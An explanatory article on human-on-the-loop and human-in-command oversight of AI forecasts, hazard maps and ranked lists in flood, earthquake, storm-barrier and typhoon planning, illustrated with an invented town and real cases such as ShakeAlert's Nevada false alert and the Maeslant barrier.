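# Human-on-the-loop and human-in-command oversight of AI in hazard assessment and infrastructure planning

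## AI results in hazard and infrastructure decisions

Weather services, city governments and engineers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast floods and hurricanes, map where hazards may strike, and rank the pipes, drains and power lines that most need replacing. These are all forms of AI decision support, in which a model produces a forecast, map, score or ranked list, and people or fixed rules decide what to do about it. Human oversight lets people check, stop or overrule such results. The most familiar form is human-in-the-loop oversight, under which nothing takes effect until a person has approved or made the individual decision. Under human-on-the-loop oversight, results take effect by default while a person monitors them and can stop or change them. Under human-in-command oversight, people decide whether, when and how to use a system, set its limits, and can withdraw it.

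### Hazard, exposure and risk

Disaster specialists use "risk" more narrowly than most people do, to mean the likelihood of loss or damage over a given period. This risk depends on hazard, exposure and vulnerability together. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference guide, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure means the people, housing and infrastructure in places where a hazard can strike. Vulnerability is whatever makes them susceptible to harm when one does.

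In an invented example, the town of Ostrey has 40,000 people and stands on a river that floods the low streets by the quay once or twice a year. The flood is the hazard. The exposure is the 900 houses, clinic and electricity substation on the low ground. A house with a basement flat is more vulnerable than one with a raised floor. Moving the clinic uphill would reduce the risk without changing how often the river floods.

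Ostrey's council has two AI tools. One is a flood-forecasting model that runs every six hours and calculates the probability that the river will overtop the quay wall within the next 48 hours. The other scores the town's 600 storm drains and ranks them from worst to best. The council can afford to rebuild 20 drains a year.

### From data to action

Using AI in a hazard decision involves five steps: data, model, interpretation, decision and action. Dublin City Council's flood-warning pilot, which started in November 2026, includes all five. According to The Irish Times' *The most valuable thing we can give people is time* (2026), the data are ten years of readings from the council's flood sensors, combined with river levels, rainfall, tides and data from Met Éireann, the national weather service. An engineering firm, EMR Integrated Solutions, built the model to identify conditions that could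 lead to serious flooding. Experienced staff review and interpret every alert. Council staff then decide whether to put flood protection in place or warn the public. Warnings go to residents who have signed up for the council's alert service.

People can intervene at any of these steps, with different powers at each. In Ostrey, a technician can discard readings from a gauge jammed by a branch. An engineer can choose the probability at which the model raises an alert. The duty hydrologist can compare the alert with the weather radar and what the river did last time. The mayor can decide whether to evacuate the low streets. The crew leader sent to close the quay road can report back that the water is still far from it.

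Interpretation matters because the same river flow can be rated as a rare flood or a much more common one, depending on the record it is compared with. In January 2024 Storm Henk flooded parts of Belgium, and a small river at Straimont peaked at about 57 cubic metres per second. *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026), an article introducing an AI river-flow model of that name, calls this roughly a 1-in-20-year flood. The team's research paper, also called *AIFL* (2026), explains that this rating comes from comparing the peak with the model's simulated history of the river. The model tends to underestimate peaks, so that history contains smaller floods than the river actually had. Compared with the gauge's own records, the peak was a 1-in-5-year flood. A town whose emergency plan called for evacuation at the 20-year level would have evacuated under the first rating but not the second.

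Good forecasts can also fail to prevent deaths. *Closing Africa's Early Warning Gap* (2026) puts the death toll from the January 2026 floods in Southern Africa at 200 to 300, even though meteorological agencies had issued warnings. The warnings did not reach people, or people did not understand them, or did not act on them.

### Forecasts, maps and ranked lists

AIFL, a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), forecasts river flow at gauges around the world for each of the next ten days. Its developers first trained it on four decades of reconstructed past weather and river flow in more than 18,000 river basins. They then trained it further on archived weather forecasts, including their errors, because a model in daily use has to work from forecasts. ECMWF has also begun to feed AI weather forecasts, alongside physics-based ones, into the European and global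 flood awareness systems.

A map gives a value to every place in an area. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) describes a flash flood map that Google launched in March 2026. Few city streets have a flood gauge, so the developers used Google's Gemini language model to extract the place and time of past floods from news reports, and trained the forecasting model on that data. For each square of 20 by 20 kilometres, the model estimates whether a flash flood is likely in the next 24 hours. One square would hold all of Ostrey and a good deal of farmland, so the map could justify putting the town on alert but would not help in choosing which street to clear.

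Maps of vulnerability are harder to check than maps of floods, since no instrument measures vulnerability. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review that European science academies prepared for the European Commission, describes how researchers ranked Burkina Faso's communes by social vulnerability in two ways, using the same data. One method was INFORM, an index whose designers chose and combined the indicators on the basis of theory. The other was a statistical technique that derives the relationships between indicators from the data. Many communes that came out most vulnerable under one method came out least vulnerable under the other, and no later observation can show which ranking was right, as the next day's weather can for a rain forecast.

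A ranked list puts assets or places in order of priority. In the 2026 Tom's Guide interview *Will your neighborhood flood during a hurricane?*, Hantz Févry, chief executive of the AI company Geolava, describes its work for the Florida Department of Transportation. The software scores the condition of roads and drainage, tracks how fast each asset is deteriorating, and ranks the assets for planners to review. Engineers and city staff make the final decisions. Févry puts the accuracy of the flood-risk forecasts for roads at about 87%, but this vendor figure means little without the share of roads that flooded. If one road in ten floods, a model that never predicts a flood would be 90% accurate.

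### False alarms, misses and calibration

A false alarm is a warning that no flood follows, and a miss is a flood that comes without a warning. Suppose that over ten years Ostrey's model raised 20 alerts, and that the river flooded 15 times, 12 of them after an alert. Eight of the 20 alerts were false, which is a false alarm ratio of 40%. Three of the 15 floods came without warning, so the detection rate is 80%. If the council lowers the probability at which the model raises an alert, it will catch more floods but also send crews out more often when no flood comes. Giri Narasimhan, a computer scientist who worked on an AI flood model for Florida's canals, says in FIU News' *New AI flood model gives water managers up-to-the-minute decision-making tool* that forecasts that are too high cause false alarms and panic, while forecasts that are too low lead to dangerous floods that nobody expected.

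A false alarm ratio and a detection rate mean little without each other. The article by Taccari and colleagues reports that AIFL raises no false alarms for floods up to the 50-year size but misses some events as a trade-off. The table in the research paper shows that for floods of the 10-year size and rarer, the false alarm ratio and the detection rate are both zero. A model that never raised an alert would get the same scores. For small floods, of a size that occurs about every 18 months, 15% of the alerts were false and the model caught 39% of the floods.

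Those figures compare the model's forecasts with the model's own simulated flood history. When the researchers used the gauges' history for both forecasts and observations, the false alarm ratio for the small floods rose to 58% and the detection rate to 50%. The scoring was strict, counting a flood that arrived one day later than forecast as both a false alarm and a miss.

Established warning services also miss floods and issue false alarms. Zlydenko and Cohen converted the US National Weather Service's flash-flood warnings to Google's grid of squares and 24-hour periods, and estimated that the warnings caught 22% of high-impact floods and that 44% of the warnings were correct. They acknowledge that the 44% is too low, because warnings of real floods that never made the news were counted as false alarms.

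If Ostrey's model is well calibrated, the river floods on about 30% of the occasions when the model puts the chance of a flood at 30%. One flood after a 30% forecast does not show whether the model is calibrated, so the council needs years of records to check. SAPEA warns that current models can be poorly calibrated and tend to be overconfident, particularly when conditions differ from those in the training data. AI does best on hazards that recur often in similar settings. Crises are rare, so the training data contain few of them, and the model's probabilities are least reliable for the kinds of flood that Ostrey has never had.

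### Seconds, days and decades

Lead time is the time between a warning and the arrival of the hazard. For earthquakes it is very short, but a few seconds is long enough to get under a table. Boone and Rodriguez (2026), in *What to know about earthquake early warning systems*, report that many countries can now alert people seconds before the shaking begins. More than a million people received an alert when a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck Mendocino County, California, in June 2026 (CBS News, *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people*, 2026).

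Floods and hurricanes allow hours or days of warning, and forecasters can follow hurricanes across an ocean. The developers of Dublin's flood warning system expect it to give 13 to 21 hours. The Journal's *New AI warning system for flooding to be rolled out in Dublin* reports that this figure comes from trials on historical events and applies to certain floods that start with rain in the mountains. In Florida, water managers use the days before a hurricane to lower the water level in canals so that they can absorb the rain and storm surge.

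Flood forecasts are usually less precise when made further ahead. *Inunda* (2026) presents a fast flood simulator based on physics rather than training data, and applies it to the Central Texas flood of July 2025. The researchers ran the simulation from nine start times, half an hour apart, using 18 different rainfall forecasts each time. They defined the flood probability at each location as the share of the 18 runs that put it under more than 10 centimetres of water. The area with a probability of at least 50% covered about 95 square kilometres 5.8 hours before the flood peaked, and about 36 square kilometres 1.8 hours before the peak. An official who waited those four hours would have had little more than a third of the area to evacuate, but less than a third of the time to do it. Even the later forecasts were too low at Hunt, Texas, where the river crested above the model's maximum.

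AIFL's results similarly worsen as it forecasts more days ahead. With weather forecasts made more than five days ahead, its typical score on one standard measure was worse than that of always predicting the river's average flow.

Infrastructure planning is much slower. Jayantha Obeysekera, a co-author of the Florida canal study, told FIU News that the same model could help agencies choose between pumps, reservoirs and levees, which are investments for 20 or 30 years. Replacing a city's water pipes, as Flint, Michigan, did with the help of a predictive model, also takes years. Ostrey's engineers could spend a month reviewing their list of drains without harm, but a drain they wrongly leave off the programme may remain undersized for decades.

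### Why people cannot approve every result

Human-in-the-loop oversight is the baseline for judging looser arrangements, and some agencies and companies practise it. Dublin's pilot is one example, and the earth-science magazine Eos (2025) describes another. The company Pano AI uses AI to detect wildfire smoke from cameras, satellites and other sensors, and human analysts verify the detections before firefighters hear of them.

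Earthquake warnings leave no time for human approval. On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert, the warning system of the US Geological Survey (USGS), generated an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes the error to a combination of issues, based on a preliminary analysis. No person approved the alert because the system is "fully automated", as its chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, said in Fox 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*. The Washington Times (2025) reports that this was the system's first false alarm, after more than 170 alerts since 2019. A human check might have stopped it, but would also have delayed every genuine alert, and a delay of even ten seconds could have used up most of the warning time.

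The volume of forecasts is the other obstacle. The AIFL researchers tested their model at 2,003 gauges. A forecaster who spent one minute on each gauge would need 33 hours to review one day's output. Staff can make the work manageable by reviewing only the alerts, as Dublin's do, but this protects against false alarms and not against missed events, because staff have nothing to review when the model raises no alert.

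People also catch fewer AI errors when they have to approve results quickly. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviewed 51 studies, including one by Rastogi and colleagues that measured how often people disagreed with incorrect AI predictions. They disagreed 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds to decide and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds, so even with more time they accepted a third of the errors. Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving people more time on cases where the AI's confidence is low, which helps only if that confidence is well calibrated.

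SAPEA adds that a person keeps real authority over a decision only while able to understand and question the AI's advice, which extra time does not ensure. The review cites work on human control over weapons, automated vehicles and medical AI, but finds no evidence so far on how much control is adequate for the different tasks of crisis management.

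## Human-on-the-loop oversight

Ostrey's council could connect its flood model to the phones of everyone in the low streets. Each time the model put the chance of a flood above 60%, the system would schedule an evacuation message for ten minutes later, and the duty hydrologist could cancel it before then. This is human-on-the-loop oversight. Its defining feature is the default, meaning what happens to a model result if nobody acts. Here the message goes out even if the hydrologist is asleep, whereas under human-in-the-loop oversight it would go out only if the hydrologist approved it.

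The hydrologist is the overseer, the person or body with the power to stop, change or withdraw an AI system or its results. An overseer who fails to act lets false alarms through if warnings are sent by default, but holds back genuine warnings if they need approval first. A town where a missed flood is much worse than an unnecessary evacuation therefore has a reason to send warnings by default.

### From undersea vehicles to the European definition

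The idea of human-on-the-loop oversight predates the term. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, described ten ways to divide a task between a person and a computer. In one, the computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it. Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control because the person sets the goals and monitors the machine while it carries out the task.

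The phrase "on the loop" spread through the debate on autonomous weapons. In 2012 Human Rights Watch used it for robots that select and attack targets while a human operator can override them. A US Department of Defense directive of the same year defined "human-supervised" weapons as ones whose operators can end an attack in time to prevent unacceptable damage.

The European Commission's definition has neither. Its *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which endorsed guidelines from its expert group on AI, defines human-on-the-loop as the capability for people to intervene during a system's design cycle and to monitor its operation. Ostrey could meet that definition by letting an engineer adjust the model in spring and giving the hydrologist a screen to watch in autumn but no way to cancel a message. The Commission mentions the ability to override a system's decision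 only under human-in-command, as something that arrangement can include.

If the wording requires only monitoring, a supplier could deliver a system with a screen but no cancel button and claim to comply. A power to act is arguably implied, since monitoring would be pointless without it, but people on low-lying streets need someone to actually be able to stop a wrong message before it reaches them.

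### Four steps against the clock

Suppose a branch jams Ostrey's river gauge, the reading jumps by half a metre, and the model schedules an evacuation message. The hydrologist first has to notice the pending message, then diagnose the problem, perhaps by seeing that the reading upstream has not changed. The hydrologist must then decide whether to cancel, knowing that a real flood could also be on its way. To intervene, the hydrologist has to log in, cancel the message and check that the cancellation worked.

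All of this has to fit into the intervention window, the time between a model result and the moment its effect can no longer be undone:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to intervene ≤ intervention window

If the hydrologist needs one minute to notice the message, four to diagnose the problem, two to decide and one to cancel, the total is eight minutes, which fits within the ten-minute window. If the message comes at night and noticing it takes six minutes because the hydrologist has to wake up and find a laptop, the total is thirteen minutes and the town evacuates because of a branch. The council should therefore plan for the slow nights, even if the average response takes eight minutes. Enough time is also only a minimum requirement, because an overseer who has it can still miss the error or trust the model despite the evidence.

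### ShakeAlert's false alarm in Nevada

ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system that issued a false alert in December 2025 without anyone's approval, does not meet the condition. According to USGS's *ShakeAlert System Algorithms*, three algorithms estimate the earthquake's properties from ground-motion readings. Other software combines the estimates and predicts the shaking, and a final module publishes the alert if it meets the thresholds. USGS's 2018 *Revised Technical Implementation Plan for the ShakeAlert System* set the initial threshold for public alerts at magnitude 5.0.

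On 4 December the software mistook readings from five seismometers for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake. USGS found that three of the stations had produced false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the data processing centres. A fourth seismometer had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in an urban area, had picked up local noise. The software had safeguards against such signals, but they did not catch this combination.

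A person probably could not have cancelled the alert in time. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2025) lists the time between the alert's release and the predicted arrival of shaking as about 7 seconds in Carson City, 12 in Reno and 15 in South Lake Tahoe. Suppose a seismologist on permanent watch needed 3 seconds to notice the alert, 10 to see that the readings made no sense, 5 to decide and 2 to cancel, for a total of 20 seconds. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* puts the usual delivery delay for phone apps at under five seconds, so the seismologist would have had about five seconds to intervene and would have been about 15 seconds late.

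If USGS had held the alert for those 20 seconds in a real earthquake, the shaking would have reached all three towns before the alert did. A warning can come too late even without such a delay. PreventionWeb's *California earthquake puts early warning system to the test* reports that the people who felt the worst shaking in a magnitude 6.4 earthquake said the alert had not given them enough time to take cover.

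In the Nevada case, the alert went out shortly after 8 a.m., and USGS had deleted its false report of the earthquake by 8:20, according to KFI AM 640's *USGS Shares False Report On 5.9-Magnitude Earthquake In US* (2025). By then, people hundreds of miles away in the San Francisco Bay Area had received the alert. Members of Congress wrote in a letter to USGS that the alert confused both emergency managers and the public (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025).

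The cancellation was still useful because an alert has several effects, and some can be reversed after it is too late to reverse others. A cancellation doesn't help someone who has already hurt a knee diving under a table. But under the 2018 plan, alerts could also trigger automatic actions, such as stopping trains and shutting pipeline valves, and an operator who learns of the error 15 minutes later can still restart the train.

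ShakeAlert has no effective human on the loop for phone alerts, although it does by the Commission's wording, since USGS staff monitor the system and change its software. According to USGS, staff also review messages for earthquakes of magnitude 4.0 and above for posting on the agency's earthquake website. By then, phones have already sounded. People control the system as a whole, including its thresholds and its checks for noise. After the false alert, USGS began changing how the software recognises false triggers, while keeping the requirement for extremely fast alerts. With a five-second window, people can make a difference through changes like these. The Commission similarly concludes that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

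The power to cancel alerts would also not help when the system misses an earthquake. The Congressional Research Service counts 41 public alerts between October 2019 and September 2023, and 12 earthquakes that ShakeAlert missed because it misjudged their location or magnitude. To warn people about those earthquakes, an overseer would need a separate source of information and the power to issue alerts.

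### A night at the Maeslant barrier

The people who oversee the Maeslant barrier have hours to intervene. Its two floating doors, each 210 metres long, can close the shipping channel that links Rotterdam to the North Sea. A computer system called BOS, from the Dutch for "decision and support system", uses weather forecasts, water levels and flood simulations to determine when to close them. BOS is a working example of a system whose results take effect unless a person intervenes, but its record is not evidence about machine learning because it follows written rules and contains no trained model.

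Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues call the barrier's operation fully autonomous in *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*. For example, before BOS raises the water level in the docks to float the doors, it sends a message to the harbour control centre. If the centre does not confirm the message within a time limit, BOS generates a warning and continues.

The barrier closed automatically for the first time during storm Pia in December 2023, 26 years after it entered service. Until then there had only been test closures and closures on the operators' own initiative, according to Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman, in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*. The official storm report, by Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues (2024), in *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, gives the sequence:

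| Time on 21 December 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 01:00 | BOS pages the operational team |
| About 03:00 | The team is complete; the planned closing time is 20:10 |
| 12:10 | The port receives an advance warning |
| 16:30 | The port receives the request to stop shipping |
| 18:30 | The signals at the barrier turn red |
| 20:10 | The doors float out into the channel |
| About 21:30 | Both doors rest on the bottom |

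The team's job was to supervise the closure and step in if BOS broke down or seemed about to make a wrong decision. Neither happened. This role closely fits the definition of human-on-the-loop oversight, though the engineers may not use that term.

The window for stopping a mistaken closure was 19 hours and 10 minutes. The team took two hours to assemble. If it had then spent three hours checking the sensors and comparing forecasts, an hour agreeing that the closure was a mistake, and half an hour taking over the controls, the total would have been six and a half hours, leaving more than twelve. To spare the port a needless stoppage, the team would have had to finish by 16:30, which would still have left nine hours.

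If BOS had crashed at the last moment, at 20:10, the team would have had to close the doors by other means. Closing took 80 minutes and the sea at Hook of Holland peaked at 22:20, so even to finish by the peak, the team would have had to start by 21:00. That would have left at most 50 minutes to notice the crash, diagnose it and decide what to do. Overseers of the same system can thus have most of a day to correct one kind of error and less than an hour to correct another, even on the same night.

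People also need grounds, as well as time, to overrule BOS. The barrier closes when the expected water level at Rotterdam exceeds 3.00 metres above the Dutch reference level. That morning, the human forecasters predicted exactly 3.00 metres. Their forecasts for the main coastal stations turned out to be between 3 centimetres too low and 58 centimetres too high. With errors of that size, nobody could have shown at noon that the doors should stay open.

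The paging arrangement fails if the computer misses a storm, because no one is then called in. During Pia the team did not depend on paging alone. The national forecasting centre had told the barrier's managers in good time that a closure was likely, so people would have known to ask questions if no page had come.

### Why the Dutch automated the decision

The stated reason for automating the whole procedure was human error. Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans (1999), in *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods*, explain that the barrier had to be as reliable as a dike, and that people fail about once in a thousand times at complex tasks such as deciding when to close it and closing it. Two of the three worked for the company that built BOS. Their account agrees with the contractor's 1989 design documents, which Mooyaart (2025) cites for the decision in *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier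 Performance*.

According to Mooyaart, the barrier as a whole was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 closures. A human decision-maker who failed once in 1,000 closures would have used up that entire allowance, leaving no room for failures in the pumps, motors and power supplies. The developers of BOS had to keep its chance of wrongly leaving the barrier open below 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the allowance.

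An unnecessary closure would also restrict shipping, at a cost that Chaudron and colleagues put at millions of guilders, and water from the Rhine could flood the city from behind the closed barrier. The limit for failing to reopen was even stricter, at 1 in 100,000, because the river could build up enough pressure to destroy the barrier. To meet these limits, the developers wrote 20,000 lines of mathematical specification and 450,000 lines of program code, but they did not fully prove any line of the code correct.

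This reasoning is weak because it relies on comparing a general rate of human error with a target for software that did not yet exist. When the Dutch infrastructure agency Rijkswaterstaat had the analysis redone, the firm NRG estimated in 2003 that the barrier would fail about once in every ten closure requests, a hundred times the limit. Mooyaart gives two main reasons. First, the original designers had used one failure probability for all the software, while NRG used one for each software task, and the lowest of these was already higher than the designers' figure for all of it. Second, the designers had assumed a higher standard of safety organisation than Rijkswaterstaat had put in place.

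Rijkswaterstaat then relaxed the limit to 1 failure in 100 closures, which required raising 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes. To meet even the relaxed limit, it improved its maintenance and gave people a formal role in repairing hardware and software faults as they occur during a closure. Mooyaart reports that the managers still struggle to meet the limit.

NRG's figure covers the machinery and the organisation as well as the computer, so it does not show that people would choose the closing time better. Automating that choice still looks sound, given how rarely anyone gets to practise it and how serious a mistake would be. But the evidence counts against the broader hope that removing people from the procedure would make it more reliable, since Rijkswaterstaat had to bring them back to reach a limit ten times looser. The success in 2023 does little to settle the matter, because even a barrier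 that failed one time in ten would have a 90% chance of closing properly on its first attempt.

### Taking over in control rooms

Operators of power grids, railways and airspace face the same problem every day. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues wrote *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* with several of these operators. The paper defines the "Last Time To Decide" as the latest moment at which an action can begin and still work. This is the deadline minus the time the action takes, as with the 21:00 limit at the barrier. An overloaded power line, for example, heats up and expands until it disconnects automatically. If that will happen in 20 minutes, and shifting generation to other plants takes 12, the operator has 8 minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and choose a remedy.

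The paper also describes how much oversight could remain as automation increases. In the most automated form of railway rescheduling, AI detects a delay, decides how to reroute the trains and carries out the change. Supervisors review the system's performance and adjust its settings, such as which trains get priority. That matches the Commission's definition, but changing the settings does not undo a rerouting that has already sent a train the wrong way. In air traffic control, AI could redraw the sectors into which controllers divide the airspace. The options range from "management by consent", in which a human approves each change, to automation in which people can revise a change only after it has taken effect. That last form is human-on-the-loop oversight if a supervisor can restore the old sectors before controllers become overloaded. Otherwise, it is closer to a review after the fact.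 Mussi and colleagues consider it an open question how far adequate human oversight is feasible.

When an operator stops an automated system, people often have to take over its work, such as running a railway. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three modes of operation. In the first, AI gathers information and may suggest decisions, while people carry out every action. In the second, people and AI both observe, decide and act, and keep each other informed. In the third, AI runs whole functions and the operator only directs and combines them. Ideally, the operator never needs to intervene within those functions, but after a fault the system has to fall back to a lower level of automation at which people can control the details.

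That is the moment when the operator knows least about the state of the system. At the Maeslant barrier, the dock doors may open only once the water in the docks has risen fully. A team that took over from a crashed computer halfway through would have to find out how far the sequence had gone before doing anything else. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 international technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, treats the transfer of control as a process that takes time and resources and has its own uncertainties. These belong under "intervene" in the time condition, and a planner who counts only the seconds it takes to press a button will underestimate them.

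One way to gain time is to warn the operator before the AI gets into difficulty. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite a design for power grids by Marot and colleagues, in which the AI raises an alarm when it has low confidence in its next action. The alarm starts the four steps earlier, provided the AI's confidence is well calibrated.

### When decision support has a default

Much AI decision support changes nothing unless a person acts on its advice, so a human on the loop has nothing to stop. GridOptions, one of the first AI tools to reach a power grid control room, works this way. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, it offers operators several plans for relieving congestion over the next 24 hours, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. If the operators ignore all of them, no switch moves. The congested line may still overload and disconnect, but the electric current would cause that,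 not a plan from GridOptions.

Ostrey's ranking of storm drains starts out the same way. If the engineers ignore the list, no one digs up a street. Now suppose the council links the list to its maintenance software, which on 1 March sends the contractor a work order for each of the top 20 drains unless an engineer has removed it. The model and the list haven't changed, but the list now takes effect by default, and the engineers have become overseers. They can intervene from the day the list appears until the day the contractor breaks ground. The drain ranked 21st gets no work order, so an engineer who checks only the 20 orders will never find out if it should have been third.

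A map can take effect by default when a rule refers to it. If Ostrey's building rules require raised floors "in the flood zone shown on the current map", each update of the map changes what people may build, without a new decision by the council. A family whose plot falls inside the line has to pay for a higher floor. If the map wrongly leaves a plot outside the line, the family builds at ground level, and a correction comes too late for that house once the builder has poured the foundations. The council could keep each new map advisory by writing a dated version into the rules and voting on each replacement.

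Office habits can also create a default. If Ostrey's engineers can accept the list with a signature but have to write a justification each time they depart from it, the list will usually take effect, even though the rules leave the decision to them. To find out which arrangement it has, a council could check what happened to the model's results while the responsible engineer was on holiday.

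## Human-in-command oversight

Ostrey's council could also control its flood model without anyone watching individual messages. It could vote on whether to use the model, restrict it to the low streets, set the flood probability at which it sends a message, and switch it off after a bad season. This is human-in-command oversight. The people in command are usually a council, a ministry or a group of managers, and they make most of their decisions long before a flood or some time after it.

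### From a 2017 opinion to the European guidelines

The phrase "human-in-command" entered European policy through Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), where employers, workers and other civil society groups advise the EU's institutions. In May 2017 the committee adopted Muller's opinion on AI by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. In the EESC's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, Muller explained that besides keeping technical control, people should decide "if, when and how" to use AI in daily life, including which tasks to hand over and whether to accept AI that may put their safety or privacy at risk.

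The opinion uses the term in two ways. In its Polish edition, EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), one paragraph recommends human-in-command as an approach for society as a whole, under which people can keep control of machines at all times. A later paragraph applies the term to employees who keep enough autonomy and control when working with an AI system. If Ostrey's council voted to buy a flood model but the duty hydrologist had no say over anything the model produced, the vote might satisfy the broad version but would not satisfy the workplace version. According to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, Muller later added that people should take high-risk decisions themselves, and let a machine decide other matters only if a person could explain its reasons.

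The *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, published by the European Commission's expert group (AI HLEG) in December 2018, did not use the phrase "human-in-command" in its oversight requirement. The draft called for more or earlier human intervention where a system has a greater impact on society, and said that users must be free to deviate from a system's recommended decision. In January 2019, the EESC repeated its call for a human-in-command approach (EESC, 2019). The Commission received comments on the draft from 511 organisations and individuals, and the group delivered a revised text in March. A month later, the Commission defined human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command in a footnote to its communication. The EESC may have influenced the wording, but the timing does not prove it.

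The European Commission defines human-in-command as the ability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it in any situation. This can include deciding not to use the system, setting levels of human discretion, or ensuring that people can override its decisions. For example, a rule on discretion might let Ostrey's hydrologist move the alert threshold by up to ten percentage points alone but require the mayor's agreement to move it further.

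This version weakens Muller's "if". The Commission says only that command can include the decision not to use a system in a particular situation. A town required by its national government to keep a flood model could arguably still meet the definition if it chose when and how to rely on the forecasts. The guidelines are not binding, so the ambiguity has no direct legal effect, but it has left people free to use the term for quite different powers.

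### Three readings of "in command"

Some people use "in command" to mean the authority to decide whether and when an agency uses a system. Others mean that people set limits in advance, such as the area the system covers and the threshold at which it acts. Still others mean that a person has the final say on each result.

Suppose Ostrey rents its flood model under a contract that the council can end at any time. The supplier chooses the alert threshold and sometimes changes it in a software update. The duty hydrologist still has ten minutes to cancel each evacuation message. One Friday, an update raises the threshold from 60% to 80%. On Sunday the model puts the chance of a flood at 70%, so no message goes out, and the river floods the quay.

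| Meaning of "in command" | Was Ostrey in command on Sunday? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over use | Yes | The council could have ended the contract on any day |
| Limits set in advance | No | The supplier set the threshold and changed it |
| Final say on each result | Only over messages | The hydrologist could cancel a message, but there was none to cancel |

The supplier could truthfully tell the flooded residents that their council had been in command throughout, but the residents could object that nobody in the town had chosen the threshold that left them without a warning.

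Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop already cover the final say on each result, so human-in-command is more useful as a name for authority over a model's use, combined with limits set in advance. The Commission's remark about overrides fits this meaning, because a council can ensure that someone else is able to override the model.

### A typhoon protocol and its numbers

Humanitarian agencies have some of the most detailed examples of limits set in advance. In anticipatory action, they help people before a forecast disaster strikes, using money that donors have already set aside. In its *Guidance* (2025), the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) recommends agreeing on the activities and thresholds beforehand and guaranteeing that the funds are released quickly. A threshold with its action and funding already fixed is called a trigger. Officials then have time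 to debate what is worth funding, because they do so months before a storm.

The Philippine Red Cross has a protocol of this kind for typhoons, described in the *Early Action Protocol Summary* (2024) from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC). The protocol covers 25 provinces for five years and aims to help 15,000 people. The federation's emergency fund approved 535,290 Swiss francs, of which 318,890 pays for preparation, such as training volunteers, registering households and storing building materials. The remaining 216,400 or so becomes available only when the protocol is activated.

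Two of the three triggers use a machine-learning model from 510, the data team of the Netherlands Red Cross. Anticipation Hub's *Forecast-based Financing (FbF) in the Philippines* explains that the model combines wind forecasts with data on housing types and past storm damage to predict the percentage of houses in each municipality that the typhoon will completely destroy. The wind forecasts come from ECMWF, which produces many slightly different forecasts of the same storm. Running the model on each one gives the probability that the typhoon will destroy more than a given number of houses.

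The protocol takes effect if any of these triggers is met 72 hours before the expected landfall:

| Trigger | Source | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Provincial damage | 510 model | At least three municipalities in a province will have 10% of their houses damaged |
| National damage | 510 model | A 50% chance of destroying more than 200,000 houses, 60% for 160,000, 70% for 90,000, or 80% for 50,000 |
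| Wind | PAGASA, the national weather service | 185 km/h in Central or Northern Luzon, Eastern Visayas, Bicol or Calabarzon, or 118 km/h in Caraga or Davao |

If the model gives a 72% chance that a typhoon will destroy more than 90,000 houses, the national trigger is met. At 65% it is not, unless the storm meets one of the other three conditions. Multiplying each condition's probability by its number of houses gives the smallest expected loss at which that condition can release money. This is 100,000 houses for the 50% condition and 40,000 for the 80% condition. The Red Cross will therefore act on a much smaller expected loss when the forecast is more certain, which makes it less likely to spend the money on a storm that does little damage.

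Once the protocol takes effect, carpenters reinforce roofs and walls, farmers harvest mature rice, corn or abaca (a fibre crop), and volunteers help move livestock to safety. Moving the animals may also save human lives, since many owners refuse to evacuate without them.

People still make some decisions in the final three days. Red Cross staff choose the municipalities based on road access, volunteers and conditions on the ground, as well as the damage forecast. A technical working group can also activate the protocol when no trigger has been met, if it finds that the planned actions could prevent serious damage and certain other conditions hold. The group can therefore respond to a storm that the model underestimates, but the protocol has no procedure for calling off the work when the model overestimates one.

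### Stop rules and human confirmation

A stop rule is a condition, agreed in advance, for halting work that a trigger has started. Ostrey might book evacuation buses when the chance of a flood in five days reaches 50%, and cancel them if the chance has fallen below 20% with two days to go. The Philippine protocol has no stop rule because its lead time is only three days. By the time a new forecast showed the typhoon turning away, crews would have done much of the work. The choice of actions also limits the waste from a false alarm, since a reinforced roof will be useful in the next storm and the crops are already mature.

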